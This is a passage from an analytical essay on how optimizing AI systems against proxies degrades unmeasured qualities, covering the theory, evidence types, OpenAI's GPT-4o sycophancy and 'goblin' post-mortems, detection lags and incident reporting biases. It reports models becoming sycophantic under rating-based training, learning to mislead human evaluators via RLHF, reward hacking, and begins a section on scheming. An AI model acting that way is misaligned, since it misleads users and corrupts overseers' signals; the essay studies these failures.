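# Late discovery and selective reporting in the evidence that optimization degrades unmeasured qualities

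## The claim, the three judgments it supports, and the kinds of evidence

When developers train an AI system to raise a measured score, qualities that the score leaves out may get worse. The score is a *proxy*, a stand-in for something people want but cannot compute directly, such as whether an answer was useful. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." For AI systems, the claim has a mathematical version with stated conditions, and many anecdotes support it, but far fewer measurements were planned before someone noticed a problem.

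Most of the cases concern language models. A language model first learns to predict text, and later stages, called *post-training*, turn it into an assistant. Many of those stages use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training algorithm makes highly graded answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a version in which developers collect people's preferences between answers, fit a second model to those preferences, and train the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

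A company might tune a chat assistant on user ratings. Users can judge whether an answer is friendly, clear and confident, but most cannot check whether it is right about how two drugs interact. Accuracy isn't scored separately, so it affects the rating only when a user catches an error. Although nobody decided that accuracy doesn't matter, training favors a confident wrong answer over a hedged right one whenever users rate the wrong one higher.

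Still, accuracy could stay the same or improve along with the ratings even when it is left out. In the formal argument, it falls because it competes with the measured qualities for a shared resource.

### Why an omitted quality should fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the state of the world by L attributes. A person values all of them, so true utility U increases whenever any attribute increases. A constraint function C also increases with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy depends on J < L of the attributes, and the rest are "unmentioned". For the assistant, pleasantness would be in the proxy and accuracy would be unmentioned.

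Their first theorem is that if optimization settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. If accuracy were above its floor, lowering it slightly would loosen the constraint and leave room to increase pleasantness, which would raise the proxy. The state therefore would not maximize the proxy, and optimization would not have settled there.

That argument holds only if lowering accuracy frees a resource that can be used to increase pleasantness. This is easy to accept in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a content recommender, because diverse content and lucrative content compete for the same screen space and attention. The scarce resource is less obvious for a language model. Accuracy and pleasantness might compete for answer length or model capacity, or the model might have to choose between a welcome answer and a true one. The theorem does not apply to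 accuracy and pleasantness where they do not compete.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point out that a quality at its floor need not be a disaster. Their second theorem gives conditions under which it is one. For every utility level, the feasible states at or above that level must form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Then, for any chosen level, a low enough floor on an unmentioned attribute guarantees that optimizing the proxy ends with true utility at or below that level. The typical way to meet the compactness condition is through diminishing returns, where each further unit of pleasantness is worth less than the last or uses up more of the shared resource.

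Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosopher's critique of the theorem, gives a simple example. Here x is an assistant's pleasantness and y is its accuracy (Neth uses happiness and beauty). True utility is x + y, neither quality can fall below 0, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is x alone. Maximizing it gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so true utility is about 4.25. An assistant that began at (3, 3), with utility 6, is now worse overall. One that began at (2, 2), with utility 4, is slightly better overall, even though it has lost all its accuracy. Degradation of a quality and a net loss are therefore different findings, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

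The outcome also depends on where the optimizer stops. An optimizer that starts at (2, 2) and uses up the slack first reaches (4, 2), where utility is 6, before accuracy starts to fall. Gaining the last quarter point of pleasantness then lowers accuracy by two points.

Neth treats the (2, 2) case as an objection, since the compactness condition holds and yet the floor prevents any net loss. He also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can surely fail when there is a limit to how bad things get. He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some unmentioned quality is above its floor today and that every feasible state with that quality at its floor is worse than today. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The assumption seems fair when the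 unmentioned quality is accuracy, because most people would prefer today's assistant to a delightful one that is always wrong.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimizing a proxy can increase true utility. If the optimizer holds every attribute missing from the proxy constant, any gain in a suitably built proxy is an equal gain in true utility. If it can't do that, but sacrifices a missing attribute such as accuracy only when doing so raises the proxy, small changes from the starting point are still guaranteed to improve true utility, provided the proxy includes the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. Revising the proxy often enough extends the improvement over many small changes, as long as the system changes slowly compared with how quickly people revise its target. Ordinary development looks more like this than like the endless optimization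 of one fixed score. But the guarantee requires someone to know which qualities matter most at each moment, and Neth replies that people who knew that would hardly need a proxy.

Including every quality in the proxy would not be enough either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that include all the attributes but trade them off at the wrong rates. Some proxy of this kind leads to the state people like least among those where no attribute can rise without another falling. In their example, a restaurant agent whose proxy includes both meals served and customer satisfaction sacrifices satisfaction completely. They note that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one.

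Competition for resources is one of several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a proxy can diverge from its goal into four types. In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest-rated answers also selects answers whose ratings were high by luck. In extremal Goodhart, hard optimization moves the system into a region where the old relation between rating and usefulness no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the developer changes something that raises the rating without raising usefulness, or breaks the link that made ratings informative. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the score, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

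*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) appears to contain a recent extremal case. The researchers trained a model against a learned scorer, which they kept fixed. Between training steps 16 and 64, the scorer's agreement with real results on whether a proposal deserved a positive or negative reward fell from 0.78 to 0.52.

Not all of these mechanisms imply degradation. In the simple regressional model, where the error is random noise, harder selection still raises the expected true quality, but by less than the score suggests. A widening gap between score and true quality is therefore weaker evidence of degradation than a fall in true quality, and the two are easy to confuse.

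### How often, how large, what shape

Suppose the conditions of the theorem hold for the assistant. Its developer still lacks the facts needed to decide what to do about accuracy.

One is how often degradation occurs, meaning the share of training runs, models or responses in which an unmeasured quality got worse. Calculating that share requires a *denominator*, the number of runs, models or responses that someone examined. The theorem can't supply a frequency because it covers every incomplete proxy in the limit of optimization, which no actual training run reaches. Neth similarly points out that we can't infer how soon the damage arrives without further assumptions about the path that optimization takes.

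Another judgment is how large the degradation is. This requires a *baseline*, a measurement of the same quality before optimization or in a comparable system without it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most examples in earlier literature of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task) are benign. It then proves that, under its conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends toward catastrophe, but that the same objective yields valuable results if the system's capability is limited by the right amount. If that is right, mild cases in weak systems are a poor guide to how severe the degradation will be in strong ones.

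The remaining question is how the damage changes as *optimization strength* rises, that is, as developers train for longer, weight the reward more heavily or select from more candidates. The harm is *monotone* if more optimization never makes the quality better. It might instead level off, or appear only after an early improvement. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results in which the outcome depends on how common very large proxy errors are relative to variation in the goal. As they become more common, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines a favorable case, in which the proxy stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. Finding out which case applies to a given assistant requires measurements at more than two levels of optimization strength, since a straight line fits any two points.

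### What each kind of evidence can show

The table lists the kinds of evidence roughly from weakest to strongest. The last two rows have no fixed order, because a controlled experiment is better for establishing cause, while monitored deployment is better for establishing how often an effect occurs in ordinary use.

| Kind of evidence | How often? | How large? | What shape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single case | No | For that case, if an earlier version survives for comparison | No |
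| Catalogue of cases | Only with a denominator from elsewhere | Mostly for the worst cases | No |
| Before-and-after comparison | For the systems compared | Yes, mixed with whatever else changed | Only with several intermediate versions |
| Controlled experiment | For the models and tasks in the experiment | Yes, with the cause isolated | Yes, if the researchers vary the strength |
| Monitored deployment | Yes, if the logs record how much use there was | Yes, if a comparison version runs alongside | Rarely, since few versions reach users |

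A single case proves that something can happen. Lambert gives the example of the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. This case showed that a widely used assistant can start telling users what they want to hear, but it is compatible with almost any rate of the same problem in other updates.

Incident catalogues count reports, which alone don't give the rate of incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that the crowdsourced AI Incident Database contained 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Its model combines the counts with separate estimates of exposure, which are needed to calculate a rate. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that its method favors acute and visible events and probably under-counts harms that build up slowly, such as dependency. Similarly,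 an assistant that becomes slightly less accurate across millions of answers may never produce an event for anyone to report.

Running the same accuracy test before and after a round of tuning shows how much accuracy changed. But tuning rarely changes only one thing. The training data, the scoring and the assistant's standing instructions may all be new, so the test measures their combined effect.

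An experiment can separate these. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals. The warm versions were up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. The Decoder reports that they scored about the same as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics and safety. A developer relying on those tests would therefore have missed the loss. The researchers also trained two models to sound colder, and these stayed at least as reliable as the originals, so retraining alone is unlikely to explain the loss. The study is limited as evidence for the general claim. "Up to 30%" is the top of a range, not a typical result. The researchers trained for warmth, whereas a company would be optimizing for ratings. Comparing an original with a warm version also gives only two points, too few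 to show the shape of the relationship between warmth and accuracy.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) comes closer to the case of the assistant tuned on ratings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), feedback on answers made the systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, but no better at being correct. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness went up, human approval rose only slightly or even fell, and evaluators' mistaken acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the original reward. This suggests that the problem came from the choice of score, not from reinforcement learning in general. Under the original reward, though, the assistant's accuracy failed to improve rather than declining, and evaluators got worse at catching its errors.

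Monitored deployment gathers evidence from real use instead of the laboratory. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance rather than safety. It recommends logging near misses, human corrections and system versions as well as accidents. For the chat assistant, the equivalent would be to check a random sample of real answers for accuracy, whether or not anyone had complained.

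### Measuring the unmeasured

One difficulty remains however good the method is. An *unmeasured quality*, in the sense that matters here, is one that neither the proxy nor the routine tests recorded while optimization was under way. As soon as someone starts measuring it, it leaves the category. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's unmentioned attributes are a wider class: a developer may test accuracy every week and still leave it out of the training score.)

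Stored copies of old models help because researchers can test them for qualities nobody had in mind during training. But researchers have to choose what to test for, and they tend to choose what they already suspect. In a warm chatbot, for example, accuracy and agreement with false beliefs are natural things to check. The theorem covers every unmentioned attribute, but the evidence covers only a handful. That handful probably isn't representative, because people have no reason to look for a quality that improved without anyone noticing.

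*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes testing systems on held-out proxies, which measure the same underlying goal but were not used in training, just as machine learning researchers already test on held-out examples. If these proxies were a random sample of everything people care about, the results would extend, within sampling error, to unmeasured qualities. But there is no complete list to sample from, so extending a finding about accuracy to untested qualities requires a judgment about how similar they are to accuracy, which cannot be made from the data.

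## Working out when degradation began and when it was noticed

An earlier version of a model only works as a baseline if it predates the degradation, so it helps to know when the degradation began. This can be hard to establish, because the date people remember is usually when somebody noticed it.

Six dates cover most cases. *Onset* is when the quality began to get worse. This often happens during training, but people outside the company usually have to use the release date of the first affected version. The *first possible measurement* is the earliest date on which someone had both the affected system (or its saved answers) and a test that would have shown the problem. The *first complaint* is when someone first objected, even vaguely, and the *first measurement* is when someone first quantified the change. *Cause found* is when investigators could say what caused the change. The *fix*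 is when the quality returned to its earlier level, which may be long after the company announces a remedy.

The *detection lag* runs from onset until someone recognizes the problem, whether through a complaint or a measurement. Splitting it at the date when the problem could first have been measured separates the delay caused by inadequate tests or access from the delay caused by nobody looking.

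OpenAI has published post-mortems of two cases that suit this exercise. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) covers a series of later models that kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The goblin mentions were mostly harmless, but they are useful here because anyone with old logs can count how often a word appears, whereas counting flattery requires deciding what counts as flattery.

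| Date | GPT-4o's sycophancy | The goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | April 24, 2025, or about a month earlier, or earlier still | November 2025, or earlier |
| First possible measurement | Before release, once a candidate version existed | As soon as there were answers to search |
| First complaint | Before release, from OpenAI's own testers | November 2025, about a related habit |
| First measurement | Apparently after the rollback | November 2025 |
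| Cause found | April 28 to May 2, 2025, provisionally | Between March 5 and April 29, 2026 |
| Fix | April 29, 2025, for the April update only | Partial, from mid-March 2026 |

### GPT-4o, April 2025

The April update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, such as better use of memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

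OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts and no live users, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version. Users were also more likely to come back daily to this version, called HH internally, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy that could have checked their impression, and it acted on the quantitative results instead.

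The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI therefore recognized the problem three days after the rollout began and finished reversing the update two days later.

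Most of the other dates are less clear. OpenAI's testers objected before the update was released, so the problem may have been noticed before it reached users, depending on what the testers meant. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI noticed the problem in time and released the update anyway. A better detector would then have helped only if OpenAI had given its output more weight than it gave the testers' opinion.

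The first measurement seems to have come after the rollback. OpenAI recognized the problem from user feedback and other early signals, and only later began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. So the six dates don't have to fall in the order listed, and a company can reverse a change without knowing how large it was.

The explanation of the cause is also provisional. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer account, it described a combination of changes and called this an early assessment. Confirming it would require retraining the model with each change removed in turn.

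Onset is the most doubtful of the six. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list GPT-4o updates on January 29, March 27 and April 25, 2025. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* connects complaints about a relentlessly cheerful ChatGPT with the March update. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, attributes the change to a series of updates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. Some of those emails may have been sent before the March 27 update, which would suggest a still earlier start.

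The onset date matters because OpenAI rolled back to the March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that the company didn't want to lose its gains in math, science and coding by going back further. If the March version was already sycophantic, users had experienced the problem for a month before OpenAI acted, and the rollback removed only the latest increase. Using the March version as a baseline for the April one would then underestimate the total change. The fix would have come no earlier than August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating. The problem therefore lasted either five days or more than four months, depending on when it began.

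OpenAI could find out when GPT-4o became more sycophantic by running the same test on a stored copy of each update. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) makes a similar comparison for three families of open models, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, whose developers saved copies at each stage of training. The answer depends on how sycophancy is defined. On a test of whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, sycophancy was already high in the base models, before any post-training. Training on human preferences then lowered it in two families and raised it slightly in OLMo 3, by 3.3 percentage points with one such method. On a test of whether a model echoes the user's opinions, sycophancy rose overall from the base model to the final one in every family. The base models scored lowest on a third test, which covers social behavior such as validating whatever the user feels.

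So, at least for these models, sycophancy has no single onset date. The date depends on the specific behavior and the test used to measure it, and a timeline should name both.

### The goblins, November 2025 to April 2026

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. The complaints weren't about goblins or gremlins, but a safety researcher who had run into a few of them asked, on a hunch, for the check to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. A word can still be rare after a rise of 175%, and OpenAI didn't find the level alarming.

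GPT-5.4 followed on March 5, 2026, with a bigger increase in mentions of "goblin". In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, pants2, a user of the forum Hacker News, reported seeing the word in almost every conversation, including three times in four messages. OpenAI analyzed the logs again and this time compared the personalities that users can choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

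OpenAI's investigators then traced the cause. They compared answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. As mentions rose under the Nerdy instructions, they also rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit then reinforced itself because some of the model's own answers became training data.

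By the time OpenAI found this out, GPT-5.5 had already started training. The company had retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 still used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model not to mention such creatures. The main practical problem with a long lag seems to be that the next model can inherit a flaw before anyone understands it. That matters little when the flaw is mentioning goblins, but a tendency to reassure people who are seriously ill would do harm for another model generation.

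OpenAI dates ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to GPT-5.1 but says it may have begun earlier. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a search through the blogger's old chats. "Gremlin" first appears there on November 23, 2024, and appears often in March and April 2025. "Goblin" first appears on March 27, 2025, almost eight months before OpenAI's first check.

These conversations all come from one person, and they are casual, which seems to make mentions of the creatures more likely. A first mention also doesn't establish an increase, since people wrote about gremlins long before chatbots did. Dating the onset properly would require the number of mentions per response for each model in each month. OpenAI could calculate that from whatever logs it has kept, even though nobody thought of counting goblins in 2024. It couldn't recover a quality that leaves no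 trace in stored text, such as whether users followed the advice.

### Why the evidence comes late

Companies tend to build tests for the failures they have already had. In early 2025, OpenAI's release-blocking safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries its investigators searched conversations for problems like fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for psychological distress. A researcher had described sycophancy as a risk in 2021, and the rival company Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, but OpenAI had not yet had an embarrassing case of its own. Once it had, it began adding sycophancy tests, though these presumably would not have detected the goblins.

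When a test exists, detection can be quick. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The version was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had picked up an increase in content flags. OpenAI didn't mention complaints in its explanation. Routine monitoring covered the quality that degraded, so it wasn't unmeasured by the definition used here. Studying only unmeasured qualities leaves out many of the cases that companies catch early.

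Small changes are also hard to tell from noise. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that made it work less well for some users. Two were meant to reduce delays and one to shorten answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and that internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The change that shortened answers had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It reversed that change after four days, but the earliest of the three, which lowered the default for how long the model reasons, stayed in place for 34 days.

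A drop of this size is easy to miss. If a model's pass rate falls from 70% to 67%, a tester needs roughly 3,750 independent tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, but a few hundred tasks can still easily fail to reveal the drop. During an earlier set of faults in Anthropic's models, the company's tests missed what users were reporting partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the company's explanation (quoted in Willison, 2025).

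A test can also miss a problem by using the wrong prompts. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of trying to elicit goblins directly. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and ten attempts at a more open question about fantasy and adventure produced no goblins either. The post took this as evidence against the theory that training on human feedback had caused the habit, but OpenAI's report then attributed it to a training reward. Even with suitable prompts, ten attempts would not show much, because a word that occurs in one answer in a hundred will be absent from all ten about 90% of the time. The same post quotes the model-comparison site Arena, which had found the pattern by counting creature words in its own traffic.

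Meanwhile, companies withdraw the old models. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, six days after GPT-5.4 arrived, so a user who noticed goblins in the new model had less than a week to put the same questions to GPT-5.1 there. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to software developers at the time. The company can presumably go back to stored copies, but outsiders, who have no stake in the answer, often can't.

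The hardest obstacle is that the approval score can rise *because* the quality is falling. In the GPT-4o case, the A/B test showed that users preferred the new version and returned to it more often, and OpenAI read this as an improvement. Complaints are not a reliable substitute, because users who believe the flattery have no reason to complain. Some users found the April version absurd enough to complain loudly, but a milder version might have kept the higher score without provoking them, which is roughly what seems to have happened in March.

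### Days for one case, months for the other

By OpenAI's own dates, it found a provisional cause in the GPT-4o case about a week after release. The goblins took more than three months, and perhaps nearly six. A natural explanation is that the GPT-4o problem was easier to notice. The April update reached everyone within two days, and a single conversation could be enough to show that something was wrong. Each goblin was harmless on its own, and the problem was only how often they appeared.

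Urgency, rather than visibility, might explain the difference, since OpenAI had much more reason to hurry over a chatbot that was validating people's delusions than over goblins. The comparison also depends on which interval we choose. If the goblins began with GPT-5.1, OpenAI measured them within weeks, then took months to explain them. If Ace Linguist's chats are typical, months also passed before the measurement.

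Two cases can suggest that diffuse degradation takes longer to uncover, but they can't establish it. Both are also cases that someone eventually uncovered and wrote up. If some degradations take three years to come to light, nobody can yet have written a post-mortem of one of those that began in 2025.

### Newer models look cleaner than they are

This last point has a systematic effect on trends, which is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that every model has 20 hidden problems when it is released. Suppose also that the lag before people discover each problem follows an exponential distribution with a median of six months. "Exponential" here means that a problem's chance of coming to light in the next month is the same however long it has been hidden, so half of the remaining problems surface every six months. The share discovered by the time a model is *t* months old is then

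F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/6).

| Age of model | Share discovered | Known problems, out of 20 | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11% | 2.2 | 9.2 |
| 3 months | 29% | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| 6 months | 50% | 10 | 2 |
| 12 months | 75% | 15 | 1.3 |

The four models are equally bad, but a person counting known problems would find about 15 in the oldest and two in the newest, and might conclude that the models had improved. Newer models have often had more optimization as well, so a graph of known problems against optimization strength would slope downwards even though the true line is flat. The graph could slope downwards even if newer models were worse, because if the newest had 40 problems, people would know of only four or five.

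Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with recent infections, which take time to reach the official count. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, note that reporting delays can create a false impression of decline. The basic correction divides the count so far by the share expected by now. If four cases have been reported and these should be 40% of the total, the estimate is 4 / 0.40 = 10. For the one-month-old model above, it is 2.2 / 0.11 = 20. *Nowcast-It* traces a version of this method to insurance, where actuaries had to estimate claims for accidents that had already happened, and from there to HIV/AIDS statistics. In the United States, the *Annual Report to the Nation on the Status of Cancer, Part 1* adjusts all its case counts for reporting delay.

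In practice, the lag distribution has to be estimated. Johnson and colleagues do this from a table with a row for each date on which cases began and a column for each length of delay. The recent rows are incomplete because their longer delays haven't happened yet. To fill them in, they use older rows where two neighboring columns are both complete. In their example, those rows contain 15 cases in the first column and 11 in the second, a ratio of 1.36. A new row with 4 cases in the first column therefore gets 4 / 1.36, or about 2.9, in the second, and they fill in the remaining columns the same way, from left to right. For AI models, each row would be an onset date and each column a detection lag. Filling in such a table would require timelines for dozens of cases, and incident databases built from reports don't necessarily record when a problem began.

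The correction also assumes that lags stay constant. Suppose people have become better at spotting problems, so the median lap for the newest model is three months instead of six. After one month they would know of about four of its 20 problems. Multiplying by the old factor of 9.2 would give an estimate of 38, and an ordinary model would appear to have almost twice as many problems as the others. *Nowcast-It* adjusts for changing delays, but the adjustment needs data on how they are changing.

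A subtler mistake is to estimate the lag from only the cases discovered so far. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* gives the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by April 5, 2020. Anyone in that group whose symptoms began on March 31 must have died within five days, because slower deaths had not happened yet. Similarly, in the invented example, the median lag among the problems already known in the three-month-old model is about 1.4 months, although the true median is six. Someone who trusted that figure would think that nearly 80% of the model's problems were already known, and would estimate a total of seven or eight instead of 20.

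*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found a median of eight years between a drug's launch and the first report of harm, but only four years for drugs launched after 1960. The more recent the launch, the sooner the report appeared. Drug monitoring may well have improved, but the selection of drugs for the review would by itself produce a trend in the same direction. A recent drug could be among the 462 only if its harm came to light quickly enough for regulators or manufacturers to withdraw it before the review.

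Small numbers limit the correction even when the lag distribution is right. A one-month-old model with 20 problems has about a one in ten chance that none have been discovered yet, and multiplying by 9.2 then gives an estimate of zero. Each discovery after the first raises the estimate by about nine. Johnson and colleagues use a modified formula for zero counts. To find out how uncertain their estimates are, they rerun the method as of various past dates and compare the results with the cases that arrived later. This check is worth copying, though for a very new model the range will often be too wide to rank it against any other.

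Correcting for late discovery also assumes that people keep looking for problems. GPT-5.1 spent about four months in ChatGPT. With a median lag of six months, only 37% of its problems would have been noticed in that time, and most of the rest might never be noticed once ordinary users had moved on. The count for a retired model should therefore be divided by the share of problems expected to have been noticed by its retirement, not the share expected at its present age.

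Even a perfect correction only estimates how many problems people will eventually notice if they keep looking in the same way. It misses any loss that nobody reports or tests for, however old the model gets, because it works by multiplying the count of problems already noticed.

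## Judging how common degradation is from reported cases

Public catalogues of AI incidents contain thousands of entries, but a developer could not reliably estimate how often tuning on user ratings damages an assistant's accuracy by counting the relevant ones. An entry exists only because somebody noticed an event, blamed an AI system for it and told someone else, so the catalogued events are not a fair sample of all those that occur.

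### How an event becomes an entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an event must pass through to reach a public incident database. For example, the event might be the assistant telling someone that two drugs are safe to take together when they aren't.

*Detection* requires a harm that someone can notice, and the person may only feel dizzy for a week. *Attribution* requires someone to recognize the harm as an AI failure, but most people would blame the drugs or the illness before they blamed a friendly answer they read ten days ago. *Recording* requires a record that survives, so a deleted chat can't be reported. *Disclosure* requires the record to reach someone who will report it, but few people want a journalist to know what medicines they take. *Capture* requires a database to pick up the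 report. The AI Incident Database relies on contributors, most of whom submit articles they happened to read, and a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, searches news coverage. *Scope* requires the event to meet the database's criteria. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, so this case would qualify, but a 2% fall in accuracy with no identifiable victim probably wouldn't.

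The chances of passing each filter multiply. Suppose one kind of event has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, and another kind has a 50% chance. The first kind then has a 53% chance of passing all six, and the second has a 1.6% chance. If a database held equal numbers of the two kinds, the second would in reality be about 34 times as common as the first.

Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic and new events to be reported readily, especially if they obviously involve AI and affect English speakers with the means to complain. One example is a chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral and prompts a company statement. They give cases of algorithmic bias that end up in court a moderate chance of being reported, and expect slow, diffuse harm to be reported rarely. For instance, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country might penalize people from certain postcodes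 until the lender replaces it, without anyone having identified the pattern.

Degradation of an unmeasured quality usually looks more like the credit model than like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, whose blatant flattery went viral.

### What a count is made of

Mengesha and colleagues suggest a standard form for questions about incidents: how many of these events happen per period among these subjects, exposed in this way? For the assistant, a well-posed question would be how many of its answers to questions about drug interactions each month wrongly describe a combination as safe. An analyst who uses this form has to name a denominator. To measure degradation, the analyst has to ask the question about both the tuned assistant and its baseline.

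A count of reports mixes three things:

reported cases = exposure × true rate × chance that a case leads to a report.

Here exposure is the number of opportunities for the event, such as the number of answers about drug interactions, and the true rate is the share of those opportunities in which the event happens. A count can triple because any one of the three factors tripled, or because all of them rose by smaller amounts.

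Mengesha and colleagues asked in how many conversations per year a chatbot encourages, or fails to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when a US user seeks support over them. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They then estimated the actual numbers from OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT and estimates of how many people use chatbots.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
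|---|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Conversations of this kind (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per conversation (true rate) | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Entries per million bad responses (reporting) | 0.8 | 3 | × 3.6 |

The last two rows follow from the others. On these estimates, the number of entries rose sixfold while the true rate fell by almost half, which is consistent because 3 × 0.56 × 3.6 is about 6. The estimates are rough because they treat ChatGPT as typical of all chatbots, and because only six of the 12 entries for 2025 describe individual cases. The other six are safety tests and general stories. With rough allowances for error, Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% weight to exposure having risen while the rate fell, and 10% to both having risen. They assign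 the remaining 31% to no clear conclusion. But no plausible error would make the entries a useful guide to the total number of bad responses, since there was only about one entry for every million bad responses in 2024.

Percentages within a catalogue also depend on how the records were collected. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools instead of only answering. Among the generative systems that acted on their own account, 54% of records about fully autonomous agents involved real harm, against 8% for agents that need a person's approval. This gap is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because the records for approval-based agents come almost entirely from researchers who reported or demonstrated a weakness, usually before anyone got hurt. Across the whole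 registry, such sources supplied 285 records, only five of which involved real harm. The other 202 records came from attacks and failures in the field, and 179 of those involved harm. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that the share with harm reflects how they collected the records, not how risky it is to deploy an agent.

### The scheming reports

The best-known recent count has the same three elements. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for public evidence of *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers or users did not intend. They also counted related behavior, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

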